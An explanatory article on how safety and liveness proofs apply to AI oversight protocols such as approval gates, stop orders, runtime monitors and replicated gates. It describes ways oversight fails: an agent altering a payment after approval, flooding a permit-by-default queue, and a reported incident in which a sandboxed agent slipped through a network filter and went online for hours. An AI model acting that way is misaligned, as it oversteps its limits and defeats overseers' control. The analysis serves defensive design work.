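# What safety and liveness proofs do and do not guarantee about AI oversight protocols

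## What are safety and liveness, and what is an oversight protocol?

In distributed-systems theory, safety and liveness are the two basic kinds of requirement on how a computing system behaves over time. A safety property requires that a specified bad event never happens, for example two programs writing to the same record at once. A liveness property requires that a specified good event eventually happens, for example that every request gets an answer. Computer scientists have used the two concepts since 1977 to state and prove facts about programs that run at the same time. Some now apply them to AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an e-mail or making a payment) and to the rules people use to keep control of those agents.

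An oversight protocol is a set of such rules, fixing which events an agent, its overseers and the software between them may produce, and in what order. People cannot approve every step of a long chain of actions, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for structured human decisions at defined points, such as approval checkpoints. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage arrangement in which deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules let low-risk ones through, and the rest go to a human. Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, which *The Law of Stop* (2026) examines, provides that the overseer of a high-risk system can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it. These examples all concern which events may or must follow others, which is what safety and liveness properties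 describe.

### Executions and properties

An execution is the sequence of states that a system goes through in one run. A state gives the value of every variable at one moment. In an approval system, the variables would record which proposals await a decision, which ones the overseer has approved, and whether the system has halted. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats every execution as infinite. If a run ends, its final state repeats forever, so finished runs don't need separate treatment.

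A property is the set of executions that meet some requirement. A system satisfies the property if every execution it can produce, however unlikely, is in the set. A system that breaks the requirement in one run out of a billion therefore does not satisfy the property. Whether an execution is in the set depends on that execution alone. Requiring an agent to behave the same way when watched and unwatched is therefore not a property in this sense, because checking it means comparing at least two executions. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement a hyperproperty.

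### The two definitions

The distinction between safety and liveness comes from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. In 1967, Robert Floyd had shown how to prove that a single-process program gives the right answer if it stops (partial correctness) and that it does stop (termination). Programs made of several processes running at once often have no intended end, so Lamport (1977) generalised both ideas in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A safety property states that "something will not happen", and a liveness property states that "something must happen". According to *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024), the exact definitions came later. Lamport defined safety in 1984, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider defined liveness in 1985.

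If an execution violates a safety property, it does so at some finite point, and nothing that happens afterwards can put it right. Write S* for the set of finite sequences of states, Sω for the set of infinite ones, and σᵢ for the first i states of σ. In Alpern and Schneider's version, P is a safety property when:

for every σ ∈ Sω, if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β ∈ Sω.

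Mutual exclusion is the standard example of a safety property. Two processes share a resource, each has a stretch of code that uses it (its critical section), and the two must never be in their critical sections at the same time. If both are in their critical sections in the fortieth state of an execution, the first forty states are enough to establish that the execution violates mutual exclusion, whatever continuation β follows.

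With a liveness property no finite beginning is ever beyond repair. P is a liveness property when:

for every α ∈ S*, there is a β ∈ Sω such that αβ ∈ P.

Termination fits this definition. Observing a program run for a year without stopping does not rule out termination, because the next state could be the final one. The continuation β need not be one that the program can produce, since the definition ranges over all sequences of states. Termination is therefore a liveness property even when the program loops forever and fails to satisfy it.

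Adding a deadline to a liveness property turns it into a safety property. "The program stops within a thousand steps" is a safety property because a run that is still going after the thousandth step has permanently violated it. Such requirements are usually called bounded response properties, and they are easy to mistake for liveness properties because they also require something to happen.

### Every property splits in two

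Many requirements are neither safety properties nor liveness properties. For example, "the gate holds the action until the overseer decides" combines a safety property, that the action must not execute before the decision, with a liveness property, that the decision must eventually come. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, though one of the two may be trivial.

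To prove this for a property P, let cl(P) be the set of executions whose every finite beginning has some continuation in P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L consist of the executions in P together with all the executions outside cl(P). Both sets contain P, and any execution in both must be in P, so P = cl(P) ∩ L. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning α has a continuation in L. If some continuation of α is in P, it is also in L. If none is, then every continuation of α is outside cl(P) and therefore in L.

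Alpern and Schneider gave the argument in topological terms, following Gordon Plotkin. If two executions count as close when they share a long common beginning, the safety properties are the closed sets and the liveness properties are the dense sets. Two years later, *Recognizing safety and liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1987) turned the theorem into a construction that takes a finite automaton recognising a property and builds one automaton for the safety part and another for the liveness part.

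A second theorem in the 1985 paper is that if a system has at least two states, every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties. This includes the empty property, which no execution satisfies. For example, "from some point on the system stays halted" and "from some point on it stays running" are both liveness properties, but no execution can satisfy both. A list of liveness requirements may therefore be impossible to meet even though each one alone always remains possible. Plotkin was unhappy with the definition of liveness for this reason.

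The theorems and definitions don't identify any event as good or bad. The person who writes a safety property decides what the bad thing is, and the definition requires only that it happen at an identifiable point and be irreparable. "The program never prints the letter e" is as much a safety property as "no payment goes out without approval". Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that their definitions were the correct ones, because "'good things' and 'bad things' are not well-defined concepts".

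The technical meaning of "safety" is easy to confuse with the everyday one. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025), which gives 30 requirements for systems of AI agents in temporal logic, uses the word both ways. It first uses "safety" to mean preventing harmful consequences in the world, such as a wrong trade that loses a lot of money. A page later, it gives an example of a safety property: a transaction agent does not invest before a planning agent has calculated the risk. A system could satisfy this property in every execution and still lose the money if the calculation is bad. "Absence of harm" is a better name for the everyday meaning.

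### An approval-and-stop protocol

In a small example protocol, an agent proposes actions, and an overseer, who may be a person or another model, approves or rejects each one. A gate, which is software between the agent and the world, receives the proposals and executes the approved ones. The overseer may also order a stop at any time, and the gate should then enter a permanent halted state. When it halts, the gate rejects every pending proposal, and it rejects later ones as they arrive. Each proposal has its own number, so two requests to send the same e-mail are separate actions, and approving one does not approve the other.

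*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) defines this kind of gate as a computable function. The function takes the history of actions that have already taken effect, the newly proposed action and any judges' scores. It then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another, before the irreversible action takes effect. The gate in the small protocol never substitutes an action, and it uses the overseer's decisions instead of scores.

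Computer scientists write requirements on such a system compactly in temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into the field in 1977. *TLA-Verus* (2026) explains the two main symbols: □P means that P holds in every state of the execution ("always"), and ◇P means that P holds in some state ("eventually"). The formula □(P → ◇Q) therefore means that whenever P holds, Q holds then or later. The formula P W Q, "P weak-until Q", means that P holds until Q does, or forever if Q never does.

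Four properties describe what the protocol ought to do. Each formula that mentions an action a applies to every such action.

| Name | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | No action executes without earlier approval of that same action | ¬execute(a) W approve(a) |
| S2 | Nothing executes once the system is halted | □(halted → □¬execute(a)) |
| L1 | Every proposal eventually receives a decision | □(propose(a) → ◇(approve(a) ∨ reject(a))) |
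| L2 | The halted state eventually follows every stop order | □(stop → ◇halted) |

These properties follow standard patterns. In *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, from the Specification Patterns catalogue, S1 is an instance of "precedence", S2 of "absence" after an event, and L1 and L2 of "response". S1 uses the weak form of "until" because the strong form would require every action to be approved eventually, including those the overseer ought to reject.

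The run propose(1), approve(1), execute(1), propose(2), stop, halted, reject(2) satisfies all four properties if nothing further happens. If execute(1) came before approve(1), the run would violate S1 at execute(1), and no later event could undo the violation. If the original run has only reached the stop order, it hasn't violated any property yet, since the halt and the decision on proposal 2 may still come. If they never come, L1 and L2 both fail, but no finite part of the run is enough to establish that.

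S2 takes effect at the halted state, not at the stop order. An action the overseer approved earlier may still execute between the two, and L2 does not limit how long that interval lasts.

The four requirements are at least compatible. From any finite beginning that respects S1 and S2, the gate can halt and reject whatever is pending, and the resulting execution satisfies all four. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, calls a safety property and a liveness property related in this way "machine closed". A plausible fifth requirement, that every approved action eventually executes, would break this relationship. If the system halts after approving an action but before executing it, S2 forbids the execution that the new requirement calls for. L1 therefore requires a decision on every proposal, but not an execution.

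Real gates have similar contracts. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, sets out four clauses for the approval, cancellation and timeout functions of agent frameworks, the software libraries on which developers build agents:

- no action that needs approval executes between the pause and the decision;
- a rejected action never executes;
- each action executes at most once;
- no further action takes effect after the caller has observed the stop.

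The "at most once" clause has no counterpart among S1 to L2, and S1 would let the gate execute an approved payment twice. All of Khan's clauses are safety properties. He deliberately leaves out the liveness requirement that someone eventually decides every held action, because meeting it depends on the approver and the framework, not the gate.

### Specifications, models and the trusted computing base

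A proof needs a specification, a formal statement of the properties to be proved and the assumptions about the environment, such as that the overseer eventually answers every proposal. Translating an intention into a correct formula is hard. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call specification the bottleneck in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies. On one benchmark, language models translated plain-language requirements into a formal planning language with the right meaning in only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of cases.

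The proof also needs a model of the system. Lamport recommends a state machine, which consists of the possible initial states, a rule for which state may follow which, and a condition on the steps that must eventually occur. Many different programs could implement the same state machine. Unlike testing, a proof covers all the executions of the model, usually infinitely many, in a single argument. A safety proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Lamport's first example in 1977 was a buffer with room for b messages, which one process fills and another empties. To show that the number of messages stays between 0 and b, he checked each kind of step once, without listing the orders in which the two processes might take turns. Liveness proofs need another method, typically a measure of the remaining work that cannot decrease forever.

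S1 becomes an invariant once the state records approvals: □(execute(a) → approved(a)). *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) proves a statement of nearly this form for a gate that requires certificates instead of human approval. The statement is that every executed action has an accepted certificate for each condition attached to it. The paper calls this result "intentionally modest" because it follows from the abstract definition of the gate and does not show that the deployed certificate-checking software is robust.

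A proof about a model holds for the running system only if certain components that the proof does not cover also work correctly. Security engineers call these components the trusted computing base, where "trusted" means only that the guarantee depends on them. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them for the seL4 operating-system kernel, whose proof covers the C code and, on some processors, the binary. The proof still assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct and that the hardware works. Khan's list for an approval gate includes the compiler and its standard library, the network software, the operating system's scheduler and the code that authenticates the approver's messages.

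Khan adds a condition on the whole deployment, which he calls complete mediation, that every action with an outside effect must pass through the gate. If a developer forgets to route one tool through the gate, S1 is still a true theorem about the formal model, but the agent can use that tool without anyone's approval.

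## What does a proof about approvals and stop orders establish?

The small approval-and-stop protocol has four properties to prove: no action executes without approval (S1), nothing executes once the system is halted (S2), every proposal gets a decision (L1), and every stop order leads to a halt (L2). All four proofs are short and start from a model where the system can change in only six ways.

| Step | When it is possible | What happens |
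|---|---|---|
| Propose | Always | The gate numbers the proposal, stores its contents and puts it at the back of the queue. If the halted flag is on, the gate rejects it at once |
| Approve | The queue is not empty | The overseer moves the front proposal to the approved list |
| Reject | The queue is not empty | The overseer removes the front proposal |
| Execute | The number is on the approved list and the halted flag is off | The gate carries out the action and adds its number to the executed list |
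| Stop | Always | The overseer turns on the stop flag |
| Halt | The stop flag is on and the halted flag is off | The gate turns on the halted flag and rejects the whole queue |

At the start, both flags are off, and the queue and the two lists are empty. Each step finishes before another begins, so no other step can occur between the gate's check of the halted flag and the execution that follows.

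### Nothing executes unapproved or after a halt

S1 and S2 follow from an invariant with three parts:

- I1: every number on the executed list is also on the approved list;
- I2: if the gate has ever halted, the halted flag is on;
- I3: nothing has executed since the gate first halted.

All three are true at the start, when nothing has executed and the gate has never halted. No step can make any of them false. Propose, Reject and Stop do not change either list or the halted flag. Approve adds to the approved list, which cannot make I1 false. Halt turns the halted flag on, as I2 requires, and at that moment nothing has executed since the halt. The gate takes the Execute step only for a number on the approved list, so I1 stays true. It also takes this step only while the halted flag is off. By I2, the gate has then never halted, so the execution does not come after a halt and I3 stays true.

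The invariant therefore holds in every state the model can reach. S1 follows from I1, because Approve is the only step that adds a number to the approved list, and S2 follows from I3.

The proof of I3 fails without I2, because the gate checks only the present value of the flag, while S2 covers everything after the halt. If a developer adds a Resume step that turns the flag off again, I2 is false after a Resume, and the run `stop, halted, resume, execute(4)` violates S2. A system with a resume button needs a different requirement, for instance that nothing executes between a halt and the next resume.

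The argument doesn't depend on what the agent is or what it is trying to do. The agent in this model can only propose, so S1 and S2 hold whether it is a ten-line script or a system far more capable than its overseer. That is much of the appeal of such proofs for AI oversight, since nobody can yet prove much about how a large language model will behave.

### When the contents change after approval

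The proof depends on what counts as "the same action". Suppose a company's gate records each approval by the action's name. An agent proposes "pay invoice 17", with the details in a document the agent can edit. The overseer opens the document, sees a payment of $400 to a regular supplier, and approves. The agent then changes the amount to $40,000. The gate finds "pay invoice 17" on its approved list and pays the $40,000.

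Whether this run violates S1 depends on what the letter a stands for in ¬execute(a) W approve(a). If it stands for the name, the approval came before the execution and S1 holds. If it stands for the name together with the contents, the overseer approved one action and the gate executed another, which violates S1 at the moment of payment. The proof of the name-only version is valid, so checking it again will not reveal the problem.

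Writing the change into the model does reveal it. We can add an Edit step, which alters a proposal's contents after approval, and replace I1 with the stronger statement that whatever the gate has executed has the contents the overseer approved. Proving that Execute preserves this statement requires knowing that the contents on file for every approved number are still the ones the overseer saw. Edit makes that false, so the proof fails at that step.

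The gate can fix this by saving its own copy of the contents when the action is proposed, showing the overseer that copy, and executing it. A changed action is then a new proposal with a new number. The gate could instead record a cryptographic hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that in practice no other contents will match, and check that the contents still match it just before executing them.

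Both remedies have the same limit. If the approved contents are "run the script deploy.sh", the gate can preserve those words exactly and still run a script that has changed since the approval. The copy also has to include the script, the programs it calls, and the web pages those programs read. At some point the designer has to stop copying and assume that the rest does not change.

### Every proposal gets a decision and every stop order a halt

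An invariant cannot establish L1 or L2, because a system in which no step ever occurs preserves every invariant. Something must guarantee that steps happen, and in these proofs that is a fairness assumption: a step that stays possible is eventually taken. (The word has nothing to do with treating people equally.) The protocol needs two such assumptions:

- while the queue is not empty, the overseer eventually decides the proposal at the front;
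- while Halt stays possible, the gate eventually halts.

The proof of L1 uses the number of proposals ahead of a given proposal in the queue. New proposals join at the back, so this number never rises. By the fairness assumption, the overseer eventually decides the proposal at the front, which lowers the number by one. The number therefore eventually reaches zero, and the overseer's next decision is on the given proposal. If the gate halts before then, it rejects every proposal in the queue, and it immediately rejects any that arrive after the halt. These rejections also count as decisions.

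Alpern and Schneider call this a well-foundedness argument. They also classify first-come-first-served as a safety property, because serving a later request before an earlier one is a bad event that nothing can undo. The proof of L1 therefore relies on a safety property of the queue as well as on fairness.

The proof of L1 depends on the order in which the overseer handles proposals. Suppose the overseer takes the newest proposal first, as many people do with e-mail, and one new proposal arrives before each decision. The overseer then keeps making decisions but never reaches the older proposals. A queue that puts urgent proposals first can also leave others waiting forever. With either queue, proving L1 would require the stronger assumption that the overseer eventually gets to each particular proposal, which merely restates L1.

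The proof of L2 is shorter. A stop order turns on the stop flag and no step turns it off, so the Halt step stays possible until the gate takes it. Under the fairness assumption, the gate eventually takes it. The assumption has to apply to Halt specifically. If it only required the gate to keep taking steps, the gate could execute approved actions forever with the stop flag on, as long as the overseer kept approving new ones.

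Both proofs rest on assumptions that have to be justified separately. Given the queue, L1 amounts to saying that the overseer always eventually gets to the next proposal. That is easy to believe of a program on a working computer, but for a person it depends on shifts, holidays and staffing, and no observation can refute it.

### What else satisfies the four properties

A gate that blocks everything satisfies S1 and S2, because an action that never executes cannot execute without approval or after a halt. If a script also rejects every proposal on arrival and the gate halts when ordered to, L1 and L2 hold too, so all four theorems are true of a system that never executes an action.

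The proof also holds if the overseer approves everything. S1 requires an approval before each execution and L1 requires a decision on each proposal, so a script that answers "approve" within a millisecond satisfies both. S2 and L2 do not depend on the approvals.

Further requirements can exclude some of these cases. The formula □(approve(a) → ◇(execute(a) ∨ halted)) requires the gate to execute each approved action unless the system halts first. This rules out the gate that blocks everything, provided the overseer approves at least one action. A second formula, ¬halted W stop, is needed to prevent the gate from satisfying the first by halting without a stop order. Neither formula rules out the script that rejects everything or the one that approves everything.

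The same difficulty arises in distributed computing. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, a 1985 paper about getting computers to agree on a 0 or a 1, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson had to exclude the protocol that always answers 0, so they required each answer to be possible in some run. The equivalent requirement here would be that the overseer approves in some runs and rejects in others. This is a hyperproperty, since no single run can violate it. It is also very weak, because a script that rejects one proposal in a million at random would meet it. None of these formulas covers whether the overseer understood what was being approved.

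### A backlog that grows without end

L1 can also hold in a system that its users would call broken. Suppose agents submit 120 proposals an hour and the overseer decides 100, around the clock, starting from an empty queue. After ten hours, 200 proposals are waiting, and a new one will wait two hours for a decision.

The queue grows by 20 proposals an hour, so each hour of operation adds twelve minutes to the delay. A proposal that arrives t hours after the start has 20t others ahead of it and gets its decision 0.2t hours later. This wait is finite for every t, so L1 holds. As in the proof, the number of proposals ahead of each one falls steadily to zero. But no single time limit holds for all proposals. A promise to answer within a day fails for every proposal that arrives after the fifth day, and one that arrives after 100 days waits 20 days.

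The overseer in this example spends 36 seconds on each decision. Cutting that to 30 seconds would clear 120 proposals an hour and stop the queue from growing, but each proposal would get less attention. Slowing the agents down or having the gate reject proposals when the queue is full would also work. L1 is already true without these changes, so it gives no reason to make them.

### Deadlines and the 35-second halt

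People usually want a bounded response, such as a decision within half an hour or a halt within a minute. For stop orders, the requirement is □(stop → ◇≤T halted), where T is the time limit. This is a safety property, so an overseer can detect a violation, which is never possible with L2.

Proving bounded response requires stronger assumptions. A fairness assumption guarantees only that the overseer decides eventually, so the proof must replace it with numerical limits. Suppose the gate accepts a new proposal only when fewer than 50 are waiting, and the overseer never takes more than 36 seconds over a decision. Each accepted proposal then has at most 49 others ahead of it and gets its decision within 50 × 36 seconds, or half an hour. The 36 seconds must be a maximum, because if it were only an average, one hard case could make every proposal behind it late. If the overseer is away for longer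 than the assumption allows, the theorem no longer applies, and software can report the missed deadline but cannot make a person decide.

Control Room, a real system that OpenAI uses to stop jobs on its research computers, has a stated time limit. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives the limit as 35 seconds from the decision to intervene until model output halts. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the mechanism in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026). A monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not. The delay arises because that software reuses recent permission results from a cache, a temporary store, instead of checking afresh each time. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay towards zero.

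In the small protocol, this would be a gate that reads a copy of the halted flag up to 35 seconds old. The proof of S2 assumed that the gate checks the flag and executes in a single step, but a cache separates the two. If "halted" means that Control Room has marked the job as stopped, S2 is false, since the job can still run on a cached permission. If it means that the last cached permission has expired, S2 is true, and the 35 seconds count as delay before the halt.

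If a stop takes 35 seconds to take effect, one agent working at an illustrative rate of two actions a second could take 70 actions first. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety measures, mentions 10,000 OpenAI agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. At the same rate, they could take 700,000 actions in that time.

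The limit also applies only to model output, not to everything the model has set in motion. A program that an agent started a minute earlier may keep running without further output. However, 日本時事新聞 reports that the stop works in the infrastructure that serves the models, so it does not depend on each researcher writing a stop function into their own code. That removes a great many programs from the trusted computing base.

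An incident on 20 September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, shows how little L2 guarantees by comparison. An agent in a training sandbox meant to be cut off from the internet found a gap in the network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

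If the alert counts as a stop order, this run satisfies L2, because a halt followed. At two actions a second, the agent could have taken 18,000 actions in the interval. A requirement to halt within 35 seconds would have been violated 35 seconds after the alert. But even if the stop had met that requirement, the agent would have been online for more than 12 minutes, because the 35 seconds start only once a person or monitor has noticed a problem.

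### Lost messages

The proofs so far assume that the overseer's decisions reach the gate instantly. In practice they travel over a network, which may delay or lose them. S1 and S2 still hold without any new assumption, because a lost approval only means that an action does not execute. L2 no longer holds, because if the stop order never arrives, the stop flag stays off, Halt never becomes possible, and the gate keeps running without violating its fairness assumption.

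The overseer's console can resend the stop order until the gate acknowledges it. The proof of L2 then also has to assume that a message sent repeatedly eventually gets through. Receiving a stop order twice does no harm, but receiving a payment instruction twice might cause a second payment, so a gate that sends its own instructions across a network has to number them and have the receiver discard repeats.

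Another solution is to make permission expire. The gate executes actions only if it has received a message from the console in the last, say, 30 seconds, and the overseer stops the system by sending no more messages. Stopping then doesn't depend on a message arriving, and the proof only has to assume that the gate's clock is correct. But a 31-second network fault also stops the system. OpenAI's cached permissions seem to have a similar effect, because a job that can no longer renew its permission cannot continue for long.

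### Several gates that must agree

If the only gate crashes, all work stops until someone repairs it, so an operator may want to run several copies. Suppose the overseer has approved action 5 and then orders a stop, and the order reaches copy A before copy B. Copy A halts while copy B is about to execute the action. For the system as a whole to satisfy S2, the copies must agree on whether action 5 executes before the halt or not at all.

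This is the consensus problem, in which each process starts with a 0 or a 1 and all those that decide must decide on the same value. Fischer and colleagues proved that no protocol can guarantee a decision if even one process may crash without warning and there is no limit on delays. This holds even though the network delivers every message exactly once, perhaps late and out of order, and only one process has to reach a decision. But the proof assumes that the processes follow fixed rules with no random choices, have no synchronised clocks, and cannot distinguish a crashed process from a slow one.

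The proof constructs a run in which the decision never comes. Call a situation "open" if both answers are still reachable from it.

Some starting situation must be open. If none were, the starting values alone would settle the answer. We could then change a set of values that leads to 0 into one that leads to 1, one process at a time, and at some point changing a single process's value would change the answer. But if that process crashes before it sends anything, the others receive the same messages whichever value it had, so they must reach the same answer in both cases, which is a contradiction.

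From an open situation, the network can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some other steps, and leave the situation open. Suppose it could not, so that delivering message m to process p always settled the answer. There would be two situations, one step apart, where delivering m settles the answer as 0 in one and as 1 in the other. If a different process takes the step between them, that step and the delivery of m can happen in either order with the same result, so the answers cannot differ, which is a contradiction. If p itself takes the step, suppose p pauses. The other processes have to decide without p, since it may have crashed. But if p was only slow, its next steps when it resumes could still lead to either answer, which contradicts the decision the others have already made.

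The processes take turns, and each receives its oldest message on its turn. The previous argument shows how to make each delivery while keeping the situation open. Repeating this step produces a run that goes on forever without a decision.

Nothing crashes in this run, every process keeps taking steps, and every message arrives, so the run meets the usual fairness assumptions. Those assumptions were enough to prove L2 with one gate, but they are not enough when several gates must agree on when the halt came, because each gate has to allow for a crash that may never happen.

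The theorem concerns only liveness. A protocol can still guarantee that the copies never disagree, and the undecided run requires exactly the wrong delays every time. Fischer and colleagues also gave a protocol that always reaches a decision if a majority of the processes are alive at the start and none dies during the run, so the difficulty comes from processes that crash during the run. They took their result as a reason to look for more realistic timing models and weaker requirements, such as a decision with probability 1. The theorem does imply that every protocol has what they call a "window of vulnerability", during which one slow or missing process can keep all the others waiting.

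An operator could avoid the problem by requiring every copy to consent before an action executes. A stop order then has to reach only one copy. Once that copy halts, no further action can collect all the consents, though an action that already has them may still go through. But any copy that crashes also blocks every action. The operator wanted several copies so that work could continue after a crash, and this rule makes crashes more disruptive than they were with one gate.

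### Networks that behave well most of the time

*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) shows that consensus is possible in two kinds of network where message delays are only partly predictable. In the first, delays have an upper limit Δ, but its value is unknown. In the second, Δ is known but holds only from some unknown moment onward, called the global stabilization time.

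A designer could guess Δ and treat any process that exceeds it as crashed. If the guess is too low, the processes may soon classify one another as faulty, and the protocol's guarantees do not cover faulty processes. Gates that dropped each other from the group in this way could end up acting separately, with one halted and another still executing.

Dwork and colleagues instead separate the two kinds of requirement. The processes must never disagree, however late the messages are, but they are required to reach a decision only if the network eventually settles down. Requiring agreement on every network doesn't make the problem harder, because a violation of a safety property, by definition, happens at a finite point in a run. Suppose a protocol works whenever the network eventually settles, but produces a disagreement in some run where the network never settles. The network could instead have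 settled after the disagreement, and the protocol would then have failed in a case where it was supposed to work. So a protocol that is correct for networks that eventually settle can never produce a disagreement on any network.

The network only has to deliver messages on time for long enough that the protocol can finish, and the paper gives upper limits on that time. For the gates, this provides a conditional bounded response, meaning that the copies agree within a known time after the network recovers, but the recovery itself can take any amount of time. The paper won the 2007 Dijkstra Prize, and the citation published by DISC, a conference on distributed computing, credited its authors with helping people see that safety can hold at all times while progress waits for stable periods.

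Tolerating t crashes under these conditions takes at least 2t + 1 processes, which means three gates for one crash and five for two. With only two gates, each would have to be able to decide alone in case the other had crashed. A network fault that cut them off from each other could then let one execute action 5 while the other halted. With three gates, this cannot happen, because two must agree before anything happens and three gates cannot form two separate pairs. Tolerating gates or overseers that send false messages, rather than just stopping, takes more processes.

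### When no decision arrives

Every real gate needs a rule for proposals that nobody answers. The gate can wait indefinitely, or it can refuse or permit the proposal after a time limit.

If the gate rejects any proposal that has waited for an hour, L1 no longer depends on the overseer. Every proposal gets an answer within an hour, plus the gate's own delay, and proving this requires assumptions about a timer rather than a person's working habits. The guarantee holds even if the overseer has gone home, in which case the system rejects every proposal.

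In the backlog example, the delay reaches one hour for proposals that arrive five hours after the start. From about then on, the overseer decides 100 proposals an hour, nearly all of them almost an hour old, and the gate rejects the other 20 unread.

Permitting unread proposals after an hour violates S1, since those 20 actions an hour execute without approval. A developer could keep the theorem true by recording each expiry as an automatic approval, but S1 would then permit what it was written to prevent. Permission by default also lets the agent get more actions through unread by working faster. If it raises its rate from 120 proposals an hour to 1,000, the overseer still reads 100, and 900 actions an hour execute unread. When the default is refusal, proposing faster only gets the agent's own proposals rejected, along with those of any other agent in the queue.

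OpenAI chose refusal for Control Room. 凤凰网 reports that if the system fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software that runs the models refuses all affected requests until service returns. This seems clearly right for research jobs, since interrupting a training run wastes money but does little other harm. The case is weaker where doing nothing is dangerous. If an agent proposes to close a valve on a leaking pipe and the overseer is asleep, refusal satisfies S1 and the leak continues. An operator can approve such actions in advance with a rule that names the valve and the conditions. This keeps S1 true without a decision at the time, but it only covers actions that someone has anticipated.

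Time limits also create a race. An overseer may approve a proposal one second before the limit, and the approval may reach the gate one second after it. By then the gate has rejected the proposal, and it must ignore the late approval to keep Khan's rule that a rejected action never executes. The overseer meanwhile believes the action is going ahead. If the gate runs as several copies, the approval may reach one copy in time and another too late, and the copies then have to agree on whether it counted.

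## Which oversight rules can a runtime monitor enforce?

A gate is a runtime monitor, a program that reads events as they occur and may block, change or delay them. Engineers can rarely prove much about the agent behind the gate, so whether a rule holds depends on what the gate can do when the agent is about to break that rule. For instance, the gate can refuse an unapproved payment, but it cannot make an overseer answer a question. Since 2000, computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely which rules a monitor can enforce, given what it can observe and prevent.

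### Monitors that watch and terminate

The simplest kind of monitor watches the steps of a program, called the target, and terminates the target if its next step would break the rule. Schneider analysed this class in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). It includes firewalls and the parts of an operating system that control access to files. Such a monitor has information only about the steps so far and the step the target is about to take, not about what the target will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Compilers and theorem provers are not in this class because they analyse the target's code, and their analysis can cover all its possible executions.

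Suppose the monitor applies a test, ok(σ), to an execution σ, which may be finite or infinite. Schneider showed that any rule it enforces must meet three conditions:

1. A system complies with the rule exactly when ok(σ) holds for each of its executions σ taken alone. The monitor only ever observes one execution, so it cannot compare several. This already excludes limits on information flow, which are requirements on sets of executions.
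2. If ok fails for a finite execution τ, it fails for every continuation of τ. The target might stop right after τ, so the monitor cannot let τ through in the hope that later steps will put things right.
3. If ok fails for σ, it fails for some finite beginning of σ. A monitor that rejects an execution has to do so at some moment.

Condition 3 implies that every forbidden execution has a finite beginning that is already forbidden, and condition 2 implies that no continuation of that beginning is allowed. A rule with this feature is a safety property by definition, so a monitor that can only watch and terminate can enforce only safety properties. It can enforce S1 (nothing executes without approval) and S2 (nothing executes after a halt), but not L1 (every proposal gets a decision) or L2 (every stop order leads to a halt).

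Several such monitors can run together and enforce all their rules, so an operator can write S1, S2 and a spending limit separately. A monitor can also enforce a rule by enforcing a stricter one, but it will then stop some executions that the original rule allows.

### An automaton for "no Send after FileRead"

Schneider specified these rules with security automata. A security automaton has a set of states and a transition function, which gives the possible next states for each current state and each step of the target. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the target. Before the target takes a step, the monitor checks whether the automaton has a transition for that step. If it does, the target takes the step and the automaton changes state. Otherwise, the monitor terminates the target.

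One of his examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The automaton needs only two states, and it starts in "no file read".

| Current state | FileRead | Send | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read | Move to "file read" | Stay | Stay |
| File read | Stay | No transition: terminate | Stay |

Suppose an agent sends a greeting, reads a customer's file and then tries to send a second message. The greeting doesn't change the automaton's state. Reading the file moves it to the "file read" state, which has no transition for Send, so the monitor terminates the agent before the second message goes out. The monitor only has to store whether a read has occurred, not the file or the messages.

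The monitor would stop the second message even if it had nothing to do with the file. The operator presumably wants to keep the file's contents from leaking, but no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly that, so this one enforces a stricter rule.

S1 and S2 need a larger automaton. Its state is the list of approved numbers plus the halted flag, and it has a transition for Execute only if the action's number is on the list and the flag is off. The list can grow without limit, so the automaton has infinitely many states. Schneider's definition allows that, but a real computer has finite memory. He did not expect this to matter in practice, and the gate can keep its list short by deleting each number once it has executed the action. Deleting the number also prevents the gate from executing an approved payment twice, which S1 alone would permit.

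The gate in the small protocol refuses a bad action and lets the agent propose another, instead of terminating the agent. Monitors built for language-model agents, such as the one in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), also check proposed actions before they take effect. Schneider pointed out that letting a monitor choose between refusing a step and terminating the target does not enlarge the set of rules it can enforce.

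### A seller who does nothing

Suppose a customer pays a seller for a service, and we want a monitor to make sure that the seller delivers. In Schneider's automaton for this case, a payment by customer C leads to a state whose only transition is for serving C. Until it has served C, the seller cannot take another order or do anything else, but it can stop taking steps altogether. The monitor would not intervene, because the seller never attempts a forbidden step, and terminating the seller would not help the customer anyway. "Every payment leads to service" is not a safety property, because after any finite wait the seller might still deliver.

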